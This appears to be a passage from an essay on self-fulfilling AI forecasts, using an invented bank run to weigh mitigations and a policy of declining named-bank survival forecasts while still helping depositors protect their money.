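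Each company's treasurer now asks the predictor whether the bank will survive the month, and it honestly reports a 2% risk of failure. The expected loss from staying is

0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000,

so it makes sense to pay $2,000 to leave. The same is true for any risk above 0.4%. If all the treasurers act on the answer, the bank runs out of cash after repaying 1,200 companies, and the other 2,800 lose $1.4 billion between them. Without the forecast, the expected loss for all 4,000 was $40 million.

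A forecast below 0.4% would lead depositors to leave their money in the bank, but it would be wrong because the true risk is 2%. Any higher forecast would make the bank fail. So the only accurate forecast is a 100% chance of failure, and a predictor that looked for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it, would announce that one.

Real treasurers would not all ask or react, but the bank fails if just over three in ten leave. They can also leave quickly. In March 2023, before many companies used AI forecasts, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. Customers were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed it.

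Most of the practices in the table would not save the invented bank:

- **A conditional projection** would put the risk at 2% if most companies stay and close to 100% if many leave. Both figures are correct, and the second gives treasurers another reason to leave first.
- **A scheduled release** on Friday evening would give regulators a weekend to find a buyer or arrange a loan. If they failed, all the treasurers would act on Monday morning.
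- **A blackout** on forecasts about the bank would leave treasurers free to phone each other, and news of the blackout could itself start a run.
- **A mild warning**, in the style of an outlook, would fail if treasurers took "slightly raised risk" to mean anything above 0.4%.
- **Human approval of transfers** would gain a few hours, but each person approving one would have the same good reason to do so.
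- **Disclosure** might reveal that the forecast relied on a rumour. If the 2% is sound, disclosure changes nothing.

Quarantine would at least stop the AI company's staff from profiting from the rush of questions. After a failure, a log could help investigators compare the times of answers and withdrawals. A record of accuracy alone would be misleading, because a predictor that had said failure was certain would look right. Randomly withholding answers would be hard to defend here, since a treasurer who got no answer could lose $500,000.

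Advance notice could help more if it went to the central bank. The AI company could report an unusual number of questions about the bank without revealing who had asked them. If the central bank judged the bank sound, it could lend the missing $14 billion, and every company could then withdraw its money. There seems to be no established channel for such reports. Creating one would raise privacy questions, and false alarms could be harmful if they leaked.

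### Who is harmed if the predictor stays silent?

If the predictor refuses to answer, each company still has an expected loss of $10,000, which is much better than a run. But the predictor would have to refuse this question about every bank, in calm periods as well as in a crisis. If it answered for safe banks and refused whenever the risk was above 1%, treasurers would soon learn that a refusal means the risk is above 1%.

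Silence is more harmful if the bank is already insolvent. New customers may deposit money they will lose, and companies with no other source of information may be unable to pay their staff. A warning helps existing depositors as a group less than it seems to, because the bank can still repay only 1,200 of them. It mainly affects which companies manage to withdraw their money, although an earlier closure might prevent further losses.

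A better policy would be to refuse short-term survival forecasts for named banks while still helping treasurers protect their money. The predictor could summarise a bank's published accounts and explain how much of a company's deposit is uninsured. It could also advise every company, long before any trouble, to spread its deposits across banks. Fully insuring $5 million would take 20 banks at $250,000 each, and some banks belong to networks that divide deposits in this way. Treasurers with insured deposits have little reason to join a bank run. If companies moved their money to the largest banks instead, smaller ones would still lose deposits, though probably more slowly.

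Treasurers could object that this policy is paternalistic, since they are professionals with a duty to their own companies and could use the 2% figure. The Canadian judge who found it insulting to shield voters from polls might agree. But the reason for withholding the figure is that treasurers' sensible reaction to it would harm other companies and their employees, not that treasurers would misunderstand it.

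That argument could justify too much secrecy, because almost any bad news about a company harms someone else. It is strongest when the reaction causes most of the harm and happens too quickly for anyone to correct. A bank run meets both conditions, but an ordinary election poll does not, because its effect is usually small and other polls can correct it.

Unequal access is the harder objection. A small company may depend on a public chatbot, while a large one can hire analysts or run its own model. If the 1,200 best-informed companies withdraw the bank's $6 billion, one more withdrawal will make it fail, and withholding the forecast will have protected neither the bank nor the companies that didn't receive it. Giving the forecast to all 4,000 would be fairer, but 2,800 would still be unable to withdraw their money unless the central bank lent the bank the difference.
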